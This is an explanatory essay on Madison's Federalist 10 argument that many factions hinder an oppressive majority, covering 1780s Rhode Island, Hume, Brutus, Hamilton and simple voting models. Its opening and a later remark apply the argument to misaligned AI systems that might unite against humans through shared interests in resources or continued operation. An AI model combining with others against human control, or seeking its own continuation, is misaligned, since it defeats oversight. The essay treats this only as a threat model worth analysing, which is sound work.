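# Can many factions prevent a tyrannical majority? Madison's extended-republic argument and its application to AI systems

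## What problem was Madison trying to solve?

*The Federalist* is a series of newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the proposed United States Constitution. In *The Federalist 10* (22 November 1787), Madison argued that a large republic is safer than a small one because it contains so many different interests that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress anyone. Scholars still disagree about whether multiplying interests prevents a tyrannical majority among citizens, and the same question may now arise for AI systems. A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If many such systems existed, each with different goals, they might fail to combine against humans for the reasons Madison gave. But they might share instrumental interests, and these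 might be enough to unite them. Instrumental interests are things an agent wants as a means to its other goals, such as resources or continued operation.

### What the state legislatures did

Madison was responding to events of the 1780s, when the United States was a league of thirteen states under the Articles of Confederation, which left nearly all lawmaking to the state legislatures. A depression followed the War of Independence, and farmers who owed debts and taxes wanted relief. One form of relief was paper money, which the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC) describes in *Paper Money* (2023) as the most debated issue of the decade.

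In the mid-1780s, seven states issued paper money, mostly by an old colonial method. A landowner pledged land, usually worth twice the loan, and received newly printed notes, which he could use to pay his taxes. He repaid the loan in yearly instalments at modest interest, and the government usually destroyed the notes as they came back. When a legislature printed notes with restraint, this put money into an economy short of coin. But if it printed too many, they lost value, and if it also made them legal tender, creditors had to accept them as payment for debts. Someone who had lent silver then got back paper that bought a fraction as much. Since there were no banks, the losses fell mainly on private lenders.

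The states' paper money had mixed results. In New York, Pennsylvania and South Carolina, merchants accepted the notes willingly and they lost little value. The notes did less well in New Jersey and Georgia. In North Carolina and Rhode Island they lost much of their value, which CSAC says the farming majorities in the legislatures intended. Debtors were not always poor. In Maryland, rich speculators with mortgages on confiscated estates hoped to pay in depreciated paper, but the state senate stopped them. Where relief did not come, some farmers turned to violence, above all in western Massachusetts, where they tried to close the courts to prevent foreclosures (Shays's Rebellion). So paper money was not oppressive in itself, but Madison was alarmed by how little prevented a majority from using it against a minority.

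Rhode Island was Madison's standard example. The Country Party won control of every branch of the state's government in April 1786 with the slogan "To Relieve the Distressed". In May the new government issued £100,000 in paper money, a huge sum for so small a state, and made it legal tender. In June it set a fine of £100 for any creditor who refused the paper at face value, with loss of political rights for a second offence. In August it sent these cases to special courts with no jury and no appeal. A debtor whose creditor refused the paper could leave it with a judge, who advertised the deposit in a newspaper. If the creditor did not collect it within three months, the debt was void and the state kept the money, less fees. According to CSAC, the notes eventually fell to fifteen to one. According to the Newman Numismatic Portal's *Early Paper Money of America*, they had fallen to a tenth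 of their original value by September 1789.

The majority met some resistance. When a man named Trevett accused a man named Weeden of refusing his paper money, the state's highest court declined to enforce the penalty. According to the Newman Numismatic Portal, the court struck down the law for denying trial by jury. The historian Leonard Levy is more careful, writing in *Trevett v. Weeden (Rhode Island, 1786)* that the judges did not hold the act unconstitutional but read it in a way that left it without effect. The legislature repealed the penalties that December, but it kept the paper money as legal tender for almost three more years and used it to pay off the state's war debt. Paying the debt this way was less clearly unjust, since many of the creditors were speculators from the rival Mercantile Party who had bought the state's securities well below par. According to a separate CSAC (2023)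 essay on Rhode Island, the Country Party kept the state from ratifying the Constitution, which banned state paper money, until it had redeemed that debt.

In December 1786, newspapers around the country also reported that Rhode Island's legislature was considering a bill to cancel all debts and divide property equally every thirteen years. Nothing suggests that the bill passed. But a year later, in Federalist 10, Madison listed paper money, the abolition of debts and an equal division of property as "improper or wicked" projects, and all three match the news from Rhode Island.

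### Why Madison blamed the majority

Madison set out the problem in April 1787, shortly before the Constitutional Convention, in a memorandum called *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. Most of its early items concern the weakness of Congress, which could not stop states from ignoring its requests for money, breaking treaties and restricting one another's trade. From the ninth item on, Madison criticized the laws that states made for their own citizens. He thought there were too many, since the laws passed in a few years of independence filled as many pages as those of the century before. They also changed so fast that legislatures repealed acts before people in remote districts had heard of them. The laws were often unjust as well, and this troubled him most because it cast doubt on the basic principle of republican government, that the majority is the safest guardian of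 the public good and of private rights.

Madison partly blamed bad representatives. People sought office from ambition or personal interest more often than from public spirit, and honest members followed leaders who disguised selfish measures as public ones. Voters could remove such men at the next election, but Madison thought the same deceptions would often fool them again. He found a more serious fault "among the people themselves". If a majority of voters wants an unjust law, a faithful representative will pass it, even if elections are honest.

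Madison considered three motives that might restrain such a majority and found each inadequate. The first was self-interest, since injustice harms everyone in the long run, but experience showed that people tend to forget this. The second was concern for reputation, but each member of a crowd bears only a small share of the blame, and the opinion they care about is their own majority's. Madison remarked that no Rhode Island assemblyman had asked himself how paper money would look in France or Holland, or even in Connecticut. The third was religion, but members of popular assemblies acted under oath and still joined in measures that their consciences would have rejected in private, and religion could itself become a motive for oppression.

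Madison then gave an example with three people, in which the interest of each depends on the votes of the others and two have an interest opposed to the rights of the third. Nobody would think the third person safe, and Madison asked why two thousand people should be any less likely to encroach on the rights of one thousand. The example assumes that the two share an interest against the third. His eventual remedy, a larger and more varied society, was meant to leave people's motives as they are but make such shared interests rarer and harder to act on.

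Teaching American History's edition of *Vices* notes that this line of thought was unfamiliar, since earlier writers on rights had mostly worried about kings and aristocrats. Madison wanted a government neutral enough to stop one part of society from invading the rights of another, but controlled enough not to turn against society as a whole. An absolute monarch might be neutral because he has no stake in his subjects' quarrels, but he can sacrifice all his subjects to his own ambition. In a small republic, the people could control the government, but it was not neutral because it was the stronger party among them.

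Written guarantees did not restrain majorities either. Madison wrote to Thomas Jefferson on 17 October 1788, "Wherever the real power in a Government lies, there is the danger of oppression," and in America that power lay with the majority. Virginia had a bill of rights, and he had seen the state violate it every time it went against popular opinion. The bill protected freedom of conscience, but he was convinced that the legislature would have established a state religion anyway if it had found that most people were in favour, and would still do so if most Virginians belonged to one sect.

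### Faction, democracy and republic

In Federalist 10, Madison defines a faction as a group of citizens "united and actuated by some common impulse of passion, or of interest" that runs against the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the community. The group can be any size and needs no organisation or name. A trade association or a political party is not a faction merely because its members want the same thing, and a majority that votes for a fair tax is not a faction either.

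The second half of the definition makes "faction" a term of judgment, so the argument is harder to test. Anyone who calls Rhode Island's Country Party a faction must believe that creditors had a right to repayment in sound money. Most people would grant that right to a neighbour who had lent silver, but it is easier to dispute for a speculator who had bought the state's debt at a steep discount.

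Madison thought the causes of faction were permanent. People reason imperfectly, differ about religion and government, attach themselves to rival leaders, and can quarrel violently over trifles. In his view, the most common and durable source of faction was property, which sets creditors against debtors and landowners against manufacturers. A legislature has to make laws about these conflicts, and its members are parties to them. Nobody may be a judge in his own case, yet when a legislature votes on private debts, the creditors and debtors are the judges, and the more numerous side can be expected to win. The temptation to be unfair is even clearer with taxes, since the majority saves whatever it shifts onto the minority.

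How dangerous a faction is depends on its size. A minority faction, which includes fewer than half of those who decide, may obstruct the government and even throw society into disorder, but the majority can defeat it "by regular vote". A majority faction cannot be outvoted, and popular government lets it use its votes to sacrifice other people's rights legally. Federalist 10 is about this second case. Madison required the cure to preserve popular government, which ruled out giving power to a king or an aristocracy.

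"Those who decide" may be a minority of the people affected. In *Vices*, Madison acknowledged that a third of the population might overpower the rest if it had the money and the military skill. He added that where slavery existed, the theory that right and power both rest with the majority became "still more fallacious". He does not repeat these remarks in Federalist 10, where he counts citizens and their votes.

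Madison also distinguished a pure democracy, a small society whose citizens assemble and run the government in person, from a republic, in which citizens elect a few representatives to govern. Most countries that now call themselves democracies are republics in his sense. Because its citizens don't have to assemble, a republic can cover more people and more territory. Madison placed more weight on this difference in size than on representation itself, and Rhode Island helps to explain why. It had elections and an assembly, so it was already a republic by his definition, but its majority had still done as it liked.

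### The case for small republics

The accepted view was that a large republic could not last. Its supporters usually cited the French political philosopher Montesquieu, who wrote in *Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that a republic naturally has only a small territory and cannot otherwise survive for long. He argued that a large republic contains men of great fortune and little moderation, and has offices too powerful to entrust to anyone. Sooner or later, some ambitious man tries to gain power at his country's expense, and the public good gives way to "a thousand private views". In a small republic, citizens can see the common interest more easily, and abuses are less protected. Montesquieu knew that foreign armies could conquer small republics, so he recommended that several of them join in a confederation. Opponents of the Constitution could therefore say that America already had roughly the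 right arrangement.

The strongest statement of the Anti-Federalist case in New York was *Brutus, no. 1*, published on 18 October 1787, five weeks before Federalist 10. Scholars generally assume that "Brutus" was Robert Yates, a New York delegate to the Constitutional Convention. *Brutus, no. 1* quoted Montesquieu's chapter on small republics at length and added a requirement that the chapter does not state, that in a republic "the manners, sentiments, and interests of the people should be similar". Otherwise, Brutus argued, the representatives of each part would struggle constantly against those of the others, and the government could not agree on measures for the public good. Because the American states differed in climate, products, habits and laws, he concluded that they should not have a single government.

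Brutus also argued that a legislature small enough to do business could not know the views of so many people. He thought citizens who knew little of their rulers would not trust them or support their laws, and the government would end up using an army to enforce those laws. He added that the people of Georgia and New Hampshire would not know one another's minds, and so could not act together to replace their representatives.

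Madison and Brutus both believed that people spread across a large country would find it hard to unite. Madison welcomed this obstacle because it would hinder an unjust majority, while Brutus worried that it would hinder citizens whose rulers had betrayed them. Distance would hinder both kinds of majority, and Federalist 10 does not fully resolve this problem. How much it matters depends on whether one expects oppression to come mainly from other citizens or from those in office.

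### What Madison may have taken from Hume

Before Madison, the Scottish philosopher David Hume had questioned the rule about size. His essay "Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth" (1752), included in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, ends by rejecting the common opinion that no large state could become a republic. Hume granted that a large republic is harder to found, because distant provinces unite more easily behind one admired man than behind a plan of free government, but he thought it would be steadier once founded. He argued that popular passions sweep through a city because people live so close together, while the parts of a large country are so remote from one another that intrigue or passion can hardly push them all into measures against the public interest.

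Hume designed his institutions on the same principle. His plan divided Britain and Ireland into 100 counties of 100 parishes each. Every parish elected one representative, and the resulting 10,000 held the legislative power, but they met and voted separately in their own counties. He believed that a crowded assembly behaves like a mob because absurd ideas spread from member to member, and that good sense has a better chance of prevailing when the members are separated.

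Hume's closing passage clearly resembles Madison's argument, but mainly the half about distance, which makes it hard for people to act together. Madison also claimed that a large society contains a greater variety of interests and so seldom has a majority with a single motive. Hume's passage only hints at this. Hume even complained that the opposition of interests in the British system, though useful on the whole, "breeds endless factions".

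The historian Douglass Adair's very influential thesis, in *That Politics May Be Reduced to a Science* (1957), is that Madison owed his argument to Hume. Some scholars reply that Madison learned about faction from Virginia politics and did not need Hume's books. Mark Spencer, in *Hume and Madison on Faction* (2005), regards this as a false choice, because Madison was absorbing Hume's writings, including the *History of England*, during the same years in which he watched American factions at work. Zubia (2026), in *Beyond Hume*, accepts that Madison drew on Hume about faction but thinks the usual picture is misleading. For instance, there is no evidence that Madison wrote Federalist 10 with Hume's *Essays* open on his desk, as Adair imagined. Madison's teacher at Princeton, John Witherspoon, also lectured against Hume and taught that reason and conscience should govern the passions.

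The dispute concerns how much Madison expected from a variety of interests. On Zubia's reading, Madison relied first on finding disinterested people to govern and treated the clash of factions as a secondary safeguard. He wanted the national government to have a veto over state laws so that it could serve as an impartial umpire, but the convention did not adopt this proposal. He also ridiculed the suggestion that a country should create more parties or class distinctions to add more checks, writing that this was as absurd as promoting new vices to counteract the old ones.

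## How is a large republic supposed to stop an oppressive majority?

Federalist 10 is largely an argument by elimination. Madison lists the possible cures for faction, rejects all but one, and then tries to show that a large republic provides it. The steps are these:

1. A society can deal with faction either by removing its causes or by controlling its effects.
2. It cannot remove the causes. Abolishing liberty would do so, but that would be worse than faction, and no government can give all its citizens the same opinions, passions and interests.
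3. So it has to control the effects.
4. When a faction is a minority, the majority can defeat it by voting.
5. When a faction is a majority, it will oppress others if its members share a motive to do so and are able to act together. Morality and religion will not hold them back.
6. A larger society contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share such a motive.
7. In a larger society, people who do share the motive find it harder to discover their strength and act together.
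8. A republic can be larger than a pure democracy, and the Union is larger than any one state.
9. Conclusion: a majority is less likely to oppress other citizens in a large republic than in a small one, and less likely to do so in the Union than in a single state.

In Madison's argument, an oppressive majority needs two things. One is a common motive, meaning a passion or interest that most of its members share at the same time. The other is concert, the ability to discover one another, communicate, trust and act together. Removing either would be enough to prevent oppression, and if a republic's size makes both less likely, the effects multiply. Halving the chance of each would leave a quarter of the original danger. Madison thought a pure democracy could prevent neither, because it is small enough for most people to share an interest and its citizens already meet in one place.

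Madison concludes only that a large republic is less likely than a small one to produce an oppressive majority, not that it never will. In *Vices*, he wrote that a common passion would affect a larger majority just as strongly, but would take hold less often.

Madison had tried out the argument at the Constitutional Convention on 6 June 1787. Roger Sherman of Connecticut, who wanted a national government with few powers, had conceded that states as small as Rhode Island were prone to faction. According to the notes in the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention*, Madison replied that wherever faction prevailed, the state must be too small. Since faction had prevailed even in the largest states, though less than in the smallest, he concluded that the country needed a republic larger than any state. He was extrapolating from thirteen states, and not all of them fit the pattern. North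 Carolina was one of the larger states, and its farming majority had let paper money lose much of its value too.

Madison gave a better reason in a letter to Jefferson on 24 October 1787, a month before Federalist 10. He argued that the defenders of small republics were imagining a society whose members all had the same interests and feelings, and that no civilised society had ever been so uniform. He granted that they would be right about such a society. The majority's interest would also be the minority's, so votes would settle only differences of opinion about the common good, and a small republic could collect those opinions most easily. Brutus had treated the variety of Americans as a reason not to unite them, but Madison thought they would be varied under any government and should make use of their differences.

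### Why a common motive becomes rarer

If a society has only a few parties, one of them will often be a majority on its own. As the society takes in more people with different aims, each party's share shrinks. In *The Federalist 51* (6 February 1788), Madison says that security depends on the number of interests and sects, and he presumes that this number grows with territory and population. A country that grew by adding people with the same interests and beliefs would be no safer from an oppressive majority.

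Madison's clearest example was religion. A sect with 60 per cent of the people in one state might have only 10 per cent in a union of many states, if other sects are stronger in the other states. Madison told Virginia's ratifying convention on 12 June 1788 that this multiplicity of sects was "the best and only security for religious liberty in any society". One state might agree on a religious project, but he thought no sect could ever outnumber the others across the Union. Edmund Randolph, Virginia's governor, had told the same convention two days earlier that sects "keep one another in order", and that an attempt to establish one would raise an alarm throughout America. Randolph also expected the other sects to resist, whereas Madison's argument requires only that no sect be able to form a majority.

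Still, having many sects does not always keep them from wanting the same thing. In 1784 and 1785 Virginia's legislature considered a general assessment, a tax to pay teachers of Christianity. Each taxpayer could name the church that would receive his money, so several sects could profit without any of them having a majority. Madison reported to James Monroe in May 1785 that the Presbyterian clergy had generally supported the tax but had since changed their tone. He could not tell whether their congregations had forced them to or whether they feared that the legislature would interfere further in religion. He had also heard of several counties where voters had rejected representatives who supported the bill.

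In the same letter, Madison mentioned that a committee of Congress had proposed setting aside land in each new township to support the religion of the majority there. Different sects would have gained in different townships, each to the disadvantage of its neighbours, and none would have needed a national majority. Congress removed the clause, but Madison was astonished that a committee had approved it. His argument about sects works less well when they can divide the benefits than when each wants to be the only established church.

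Paper money is a harder case for Madison's argument. Every state has debtors and creditors, so debtors in all thirteen states may agree on paper money. Madison told Jefferson that each economic class would subdivide according to soils, crops and branches of trade. Those differences would separate a tobacco planter from a fisherman on many questions, but not obviously on paper money if both were in debt.

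Madison's argument in Federalist 10 is different. He says a "rage" for paper money is less likely to spread through the whole Union than through one state, just as it is less likely to spread through a state than through one county. Timing matters here as much as variety, because a passion that spreads through Rhode Island one year and Georgia three years later never has a national majority behind it. However, seven of the thirteen states had issued paper money within a few years of one another. This suggests that an economic depression can give people in distant places the same motive at the same time, though it is not a clear case of a national majority faction, since most of those states did not intend to defraud creditors.

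Alexander Hamilton raised this difficulty before Madison had published anything. The Quill Project's records include Hamilton's undated notes on "Maddisons Theory", which the editor assigned to the debate of 6 June because they seem to answer Madison's speeches that day. Hamilton found some truth in the theory but thought it proved less than Madison supposed. He could easily imagine popular support for paper money spreading through all the eastern states. He also expected that people who lacked small interests in common would find larger ones, and would divide by region into eastern, middle and southern states, or between commercial and non-commercial states. If so, a country with hundreds of interests might still have only two or three sides in a vote.

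### Why acting together becomes harder

Madison thought that even if a majority came to share an unjust motive, the republic's size would hinder it, because its members would find it difficult to "discover their own strength". A Georgia farmer who wants his debts cancelled knows what his neighbours think, but he may not know that most farmers in Massachusetts agree with him. If he believes he is in a small minority, he has little reason to organise, and if everyone in the majority reasons this way, none of them will act.

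Madison returned to this point four years later in *Public Opinion*, in the *National Gazette* (19 December 1791). He wrote that the larger a country is, the harder its real opinion is to find out and the easier it is to counterfeit. People also defer more to what they take the general opinion to be, since each person feels less significant in a larger country. He thought this strengthened a government's authority but might be bad for liberty. Uncertainty about other people's views can therefore keep the members of a majority from realizing they are one, and can help a minority pass for a majority.

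Distance makes communication slower and more expensive, and Madison expected it to make acting together harder even after people had learned their strength. But this protection weakens as communication improves. In *Public Opinion* he wrote that good roads, trade, newspapers and representatives travelling to and from the capital were all "equivalent to a contraction of territorial limits". The variety of interests may protect for longer than distance does, because better communication does not give planters and fishermen the same occupation.

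Hamilton objected more bluntly to the argument from distance. He noted that even if representatives came from half the globe, they would "meet in one room" and be subject to all the passions of a popular assembly. Distance might therefore keep voters apart without separating their legislators, so within the legislature Madison has to rely mainly on members answering to constituents with different interests.

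The last obstacle Madison sees to an oppressive majority is distrust. When people know that their purpose is unjust or dishonourable, he argues, distrust checks communication between them "in proportion to the number whose concurrence is necessary". Anyone who proposes a dishonest scheme may be betrayed by the person he approaches, and forming a larger majority means approaching more people. If each accomplice independently had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the secret, a plot that needed 100 people would stay secret about 37 per cent of the time, and one that needed 1,000 would stay secret about once in 23,000 times. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the chance of secrecy could fall even faster than in proportion to the number of people.

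This works only if the members feel guilty, or at least need secrecy. The political scientist George Carey (1995), in *Madison's Theory of the Republic*, points out that it assumes shared standards of justice, which even a faction's leaders recognise they are violating. He doubts that this fits the ruthless factions Madison describes elsewhere. Madison's letter to Jefferson supports Carey, since it says that majorities often treat whatever is useful to them as honest. Rhode Island's Country Party did not need secrecy, since it campaigned openly and won. Carey does think the many interests in a large republic might distrust one another enough to prevent united action, whether or not they feel guilty.

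Distrust can obstruct good projects as well. In *Vices*, Madison had explained why the states did not pay what Congress requested. Each doubted that the others would comply, and this might prevent any of them from complying even if all were willing. Nobody in that example has a dishonourable purpose. The fear of exposure mainly hinders the unjust, but the fear that others will not do their share can stop anyone.

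### Do large districts elect better representatives?

In Federalist 10, Madison also hoped that elected representatives would "refine and enlarge the public views", because they might see the country's true interest more clearly than the people would if they met in person. But he admitted that men with local prejudices or sinister designs might instead win election and then betray the voters. He therefore argued, for two reasons, that a large republic was more likely than a small one to choose good representatives.

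His first reason is that a large republic has more fit candidates for each seat. Every legislature needs enough members to guard against a conspiracy of a few, but not so many that it becomes a confused crowd, so the number of seats grows more slowly than the population. If one citizen in a hundred is fit for office, a republic of 10,000 citizens with 50 seats has two fit candidates for each seat, while a republic of a million with 200 seats has fifty. His second reason is that bribery and similar tricks are harder to use on a large electorate, so voters in large districts are more likely to choose people of merit and established reputation.

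A larger pool does not guarantee a better choice. Carey's analogy is a school of 5,000 pupils, which should field a better football team than a school of 500 unless its coach picks badly. In his notes, Hamilton also questioned the second reason. He thought that small parts of a large district often decided its elections, that its voters knew less about the candidates, and that demagogues could be prominent men with wide influence.

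The convention heard conflicting evidence about whether representatives were better than their voters. George Mason of Virginia said that state legislatures had issued paper money when the people opposed it. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney said that most South Carolinians wanted paper money to be legal tender, and that their legislature had refused out of some regard for its reputation. If both men were right, representatives can act either better or worse than the majority wishes. Pinckney's example also counts against Madison's view that concern for reputation does little to restrain an assembly.

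Madison recognised that districts could be too large. A representative with too many electors would know too little about their local circumstances, though one with too few would be too attached to those circumstances to consider national questions. Madison thought the Constitution dealt with this by leaving local matters to the state legislatures.

Madison gave this argument about representation less weight than the one about variety. In Federalist 10, he writes that the greater number of citizens and extent of territory "principally" make factions less dangerous in a republic. In *Vices*, he called the election of good representatives an "auxiliary" aim. He had good reason to rank them this way, because he did not expect enlightened statesmen always to be in charge, and because a faithful representative of an unjust majority will vote for unjust laws. Variety is supposed to help even when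 the representatives are mediocre. But the ranking can be disputed. Hamilton recorded the difficulty of combining and the refinement of representation as two principles side by side, and Zubia's reading of Madison puts disinterested rulers first.

### The stronger claim in Federalist 51

Madison restated the argument about variety in Federalist 51, which is better known for defending the separation of powers. He considered two ways to protect a minority. One is to create a power independent of society, such as a hereditary king, but that power may side with an unjust majority. The other is to include so many kinds of citizens that an unjust majority becomes improbable. On this view, a republic needs to be large to remain a republic. Madison predicted that if Rhode Island were left to itself, its majorities would govern so oppressively that the very factions responsible would soon call for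 some power independent of the people.

Madison goes further in Federalist 51 than in Federalist 10, which claims that unjust majorities will be less common in a large republic. He now says that in the extended republic of the United States, a majority of the whole society could seldom form on any principles other than "those of justice and the general good". That means a majority that does form will usually be just, which does not follow from the claim in Federalist 10.

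Suppose that a small republic produces forty just and forty unjust majorities over some period, and that a large republic prevents nine-tenths of each kind from forming. The large republic will produce only four unjust majorities, as Federalist 10 predicts, but also only four just ones, so half of its majorities will still be unjust. For the stronger claim to be true, size has to obstruct unjust majorities much more than just ones. Dahl and others later objected that it may obstruct both.

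The difference matters most to a minority that already faces a majority. Knowing that such majorities are rare doesn't help it, because it needs some reason to think that this one is fair. Madison's case against a king requires only the weaker claim that such majorities are rare, since a minority in less danger overall has less reason to want an independent protector.

Distrust might partly fill the gap, so far as it falls mainly on people with something to hide. Another possibility, suggested in the introduction to Teaching American History's edition, *Federalist No. 51*, is that people with widely different private interests will agree only on measures that serve justice and the general good. A harbour defence that protects everyone can attract support from every group, while a tax exemption for one group attracts only that group. But groups that share no principle can also build a majority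 by logrolling, which means trading votes so that each supports the others' demands. Ten such groups can pass ten privileges at the expense of everyone else. The land grants for local religious majorities would have been well suited to this kind of trade.

Carey, who calls the stronger claim "startling", has a more promising explanation. If a country has many interests, most legislators will have no personal or local stake in any particular dispute. They can act as a sort of jury between the parties, and since they gain nothing from injustice, they are more likely to judge by the community's accepted standards. This would give just proposals an advantage over unjust ones. The explanation also connects variety with representation, because uninvolved members can only decide a dispute if they are in the legislature, and it answers Madison's complaint that legislators are judges in their own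 cases. But Carey believes this jury role depends on a fairly passive government. Once the government distributes benefits to almost every group, few members remain neutral and vote trading becomes normal.

Teaching American History's essay *Federalist 51* argues that majorities in a large republic will sometimes be unjust, but less often. This claim is easier to defend than Madison's "seldom", but if it is about the share of majorities that are unjust, it still depends on something favouring just majorities over unjust ones.

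### When is a republic too large?

In the letter to Jefferson, Madison wrote that "divide and rule", the hated maxim of tyrants, was, with certain qualifications, the only policy by which a republic could be governed justly. He added that his doctrine holds only in "a sphere of a mean extent". If the sphere is too small, an unjust majority can combine too easily against the weaker party. If it is too large, "a defensive concert may be rendered too difficult" against oppression by those in office.

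Six days earlier, Brutus had published a very similar worry, that citizens would be too scattered to replace their representatives. Citizens who want to remove corrupt rulers have to learn that others share their grievance, communicate over long distances and trust one another to act, just as an unjust majority must. These obstacles hinder officials less, because officials are few and already work together. The citizens' one advantage is that they have no shameful purpose to hide, so they need not fear being exposed by one another, at least while the government leaves them free to speak.

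Federalist 10 omits this limit. The only "mean" it mentions is for the number of voters per representative. Federalist 51 says that a larger society is more capable of governing itself "provided it lie within a practicable sphere", and adds that a federal system can make this sphere very large. Neither essay explains how to tell when a republic has grown too large.

Madison was more explicit after the new government began. In *Government*, in the *National Gazette* (2 January 1792), he argued that monarchy was even less suitable for a large state than for a small one, partly because a bad king has less to fear from combinations against him as his territory grows. A month earlier, in an essay on consolidation that Teaching American History reprints, he had argued that if the United States abolished its state governments, which he called "local organs", ten or twenty million people spread over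 so large an area could not combine their opinions. At first they would be unable to act together, then their scattered protests would have no effect, and eventually they would fall silent and leave the government to direct itself.

State governments were therefore part of Madison's solution to the problem of size. They give citizens a ready-made way to act together against national officials, and a faction that captures one state government still controls only that state. But state governments also give factions a place to organise, as Rhode Island had shown.

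In the essay on consolidation, Madison also urges Americans to overcome local prejudices and "mistaken rivalships" and to unite the states in "one harmonious interest". The less their interests seem to differ, he writes, the more surely they will notice oppression and defend themselves against it. This is hard to reconcile with Federalist 10, where in 1787 he wanted differences of interest to keep a majority from uniting. By 1791 he was leading the opposition to Treasury Secretary Hamilton's policies and worried more about the people in office, whom a divided public would be less able to resist.

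## Does adding more interests really make an oppressive majority less likely?

A simple model shows which assumptions Madison's argument needs. Suppose a society consists of equally large groups, and someone proposes a plan that would oppress a minority. Each group favours the plan with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and the plan passes if more than half of the groups favour it. It passes about 35 per cent of the time with 3 groups, 25 per cent with 11 groups, and only 2 per cent with 101 groups. These figures are illustrative and don't estimate the risk in any real country.

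Coin tosses work the same way. A coin that lands heads 40 per cent of the time will often give two heads in three tosses but very seldom 51 in 101, because the share of heads settles near 40 per cent over many tosses. The result reverses if each group favours the plan with probability 0.6. The plan then passes 65 per cent of the time with 3 groups, 75 per cent with 11 and 98 per cent with 101. Adding groups makes the outcome more predictable, which helps only if the typical group leans against the plan.

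The French mathematician Condorcet had proved a result of this kind in 1785, two years before Federalist 10. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Condorcet considered jurors who are each right independently, with the same probability above one half. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority is right rises towards certainty. Madison's argument needs a version of this theorem about groups deciding whether to oppress. If each group is more likely than not to reject oppression, a society with enough groups will almost always reject it, but if each is more likely than not to favour oppression, such a society will almost always oppress.

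Much therefore depends on which plans attract the typical group. Few groups will favour a plan that benefits only one of them, such as making one sect the established church. But a plan with few victims may appeal to nearly everyone. If a country confiscated the property of one small, rich group and shared it among all the others, every other group would gain, and dividing those groups further would not protect the victims. Madison's argument is therefore weakest where a small minority has something that everyone else wants.

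The model might also support Madison's stronger claim in Federalist 51, that majorities in a large republic will usually be just. Suppose each group favours a just plan with probability 0.6 and an unjust one with probability 0.4. A society of 101 groups would pass 98 per cent of the just plans and 2 per cent of the unjust ones, while a society of 3 groups would pass 65 and 35 per cent. Having more groups would therefore make just plans more likely to pass and unjust ones less likely. But this assumes that most groups usually lean towards justice, and Madison did not want to depend on people's morals.

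The groups must also be similar in size. Suppose that one group has 40 per cent of the votes and 100 small groups share the rest equally. If the large group favours the plan, the plan needs only 17 of the small groups, and if each has a 0.4 chance of agreeing, it will almost certainly pass. If the large group is opposed, the plan needs 84 of the small groups and will almost certainly fail. The risk is therefore about 40 per cent, the chance that the large group favours the plan, even with 101 groups.

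### When a common passion moves every group

Real groups are seldom independent. Suppose each group usually favours the plan with probability 0.4, as before, but one time in ten a common passion, such as a panic about debt, raises that probability to 0.8 for every group. The table compares this case with the independent ones.

| Number of groups | Risk if each favours the plan with probability 0.4 | Risk if each favours it with probability 0.6 | Risk if 0.4, but 0.8 for all one time in ten |
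|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 41% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% | 32% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | 12% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 10% |

Adding groups still lowers the risk in ordinary times, but it doesn't protect against the common passion. Whenever that passion occurs, a large society is almost certain to pass the plan, so the risk never falls below about 10 per cent, however many groups there are.

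This dependence could be hard to notice in advance. Each group in the last column favours the plan 44 per cent of the time. Two such groups would both favour it 19 per cent of the time if they were independent, and the common passion raises this only to 21 per cent, so someone who watched just two groups could easily think they were independent. But if all 1,001 groups really were independent, they would pass the plan less than once in 10,000 times.

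Keeping the groups apart does not make them independent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that votes are independent just because voters do not influence one another. Jurors who never speak to each other may still hear the same misleading witness, share the same mistaken concepts or sit in the same hot room. Such common causes usually make people err together, so Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the conclusion that a huge group is infallible, although they think larger groups can still be more reliable. The depression of the 1780s was a common cause that made debtors in distant states want paper money.

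Common causes can also make oppression less likely. A widely shared belief in religious liberty, for example, could make every group less likely to persecute. Some groups are also less likely to agree than independent groups would be. If a tariff benefits manufacturers at the expense of landowners, support from one group predicts opposition from the other, which makes a majority harder to form. Madison's argument therefore depends on groups being independent or opposed, as well as numerous. Adding groups that respond to events in the same way gives a society little extra protection, whether they are farming districts or AI systems that measurements show to be very similar.

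### How much does distrust add?

Madison's point about distrust also depends on independence. Suppose each accomplice has an independent 5 per cent chance of informing on the others. A plot of 3 people, enough for a majority on a committee of five, would then stay secret about 86 per cent of the time, but a plot of 50, enough for a majority in an assembly of 99, would stay secret only about 8 per cent of the time.

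Suppose instead that half of all plots form among close allies who never inform, and half among people who each inform with probability 10 per cent. The average chance of informing is still 5 per cent, and a plot of 3 still stays secret 86 per cent of the time. But a plot of 50 stays secret about 50 per cent of the time instead of 8 per cent, because plots among close allies stay secret at any size. Distrust is therefore weaker protection against a sect or party whose members are loyal to one another than against a crowd of strangers.

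Distrust also does not hinder majorities that act openly, as Rhode Island's did. Legislators often trade votes, or logroll, in the open. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock observed that Americans call open logrolling bad but attach no real stigma to the people who do it.

### Building a majority without a common motive

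Logrolling, which needs no common motive, is a more serious problem for Madison than a common passion. Buchanan and Tullock's example is a township of 100 farmers who vote on repairs to local roads and share the cost through a property tax. Only four or five farmers use each road. If the township voted on each road separately and everyone considered only his own interest, every repair would fail by an overwhelming majority. Madison's multiplicity of interests would keep a majority from combining to tax the rest, but the roads would fall into ruin.

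But the farmers can promise to support one another's repairs. If 51 of them make such a bargain, the other 49 pay towards roads they do not use and never have their own repaired. The 51 have no shared passion and no road in common, and they agree only on the exchange. They also spend too much, because each weighs his own benefit against his own taxes and ignores what the 49 pay.

Buchanan and Tullock did not expect these 51 farmers to stay together. The 49 could attract two of them by promising excellent maintenance on their roads, and the new majority could be broken up just as easily. They predicted overlapping bargains, with each farmer finding a different set of 50 partners. Every road would then be in better repair than its users would have chosen if they had paid the full cost. All 100 farmers would pay for bargains made by others, so no single group would be the oppressed minority.

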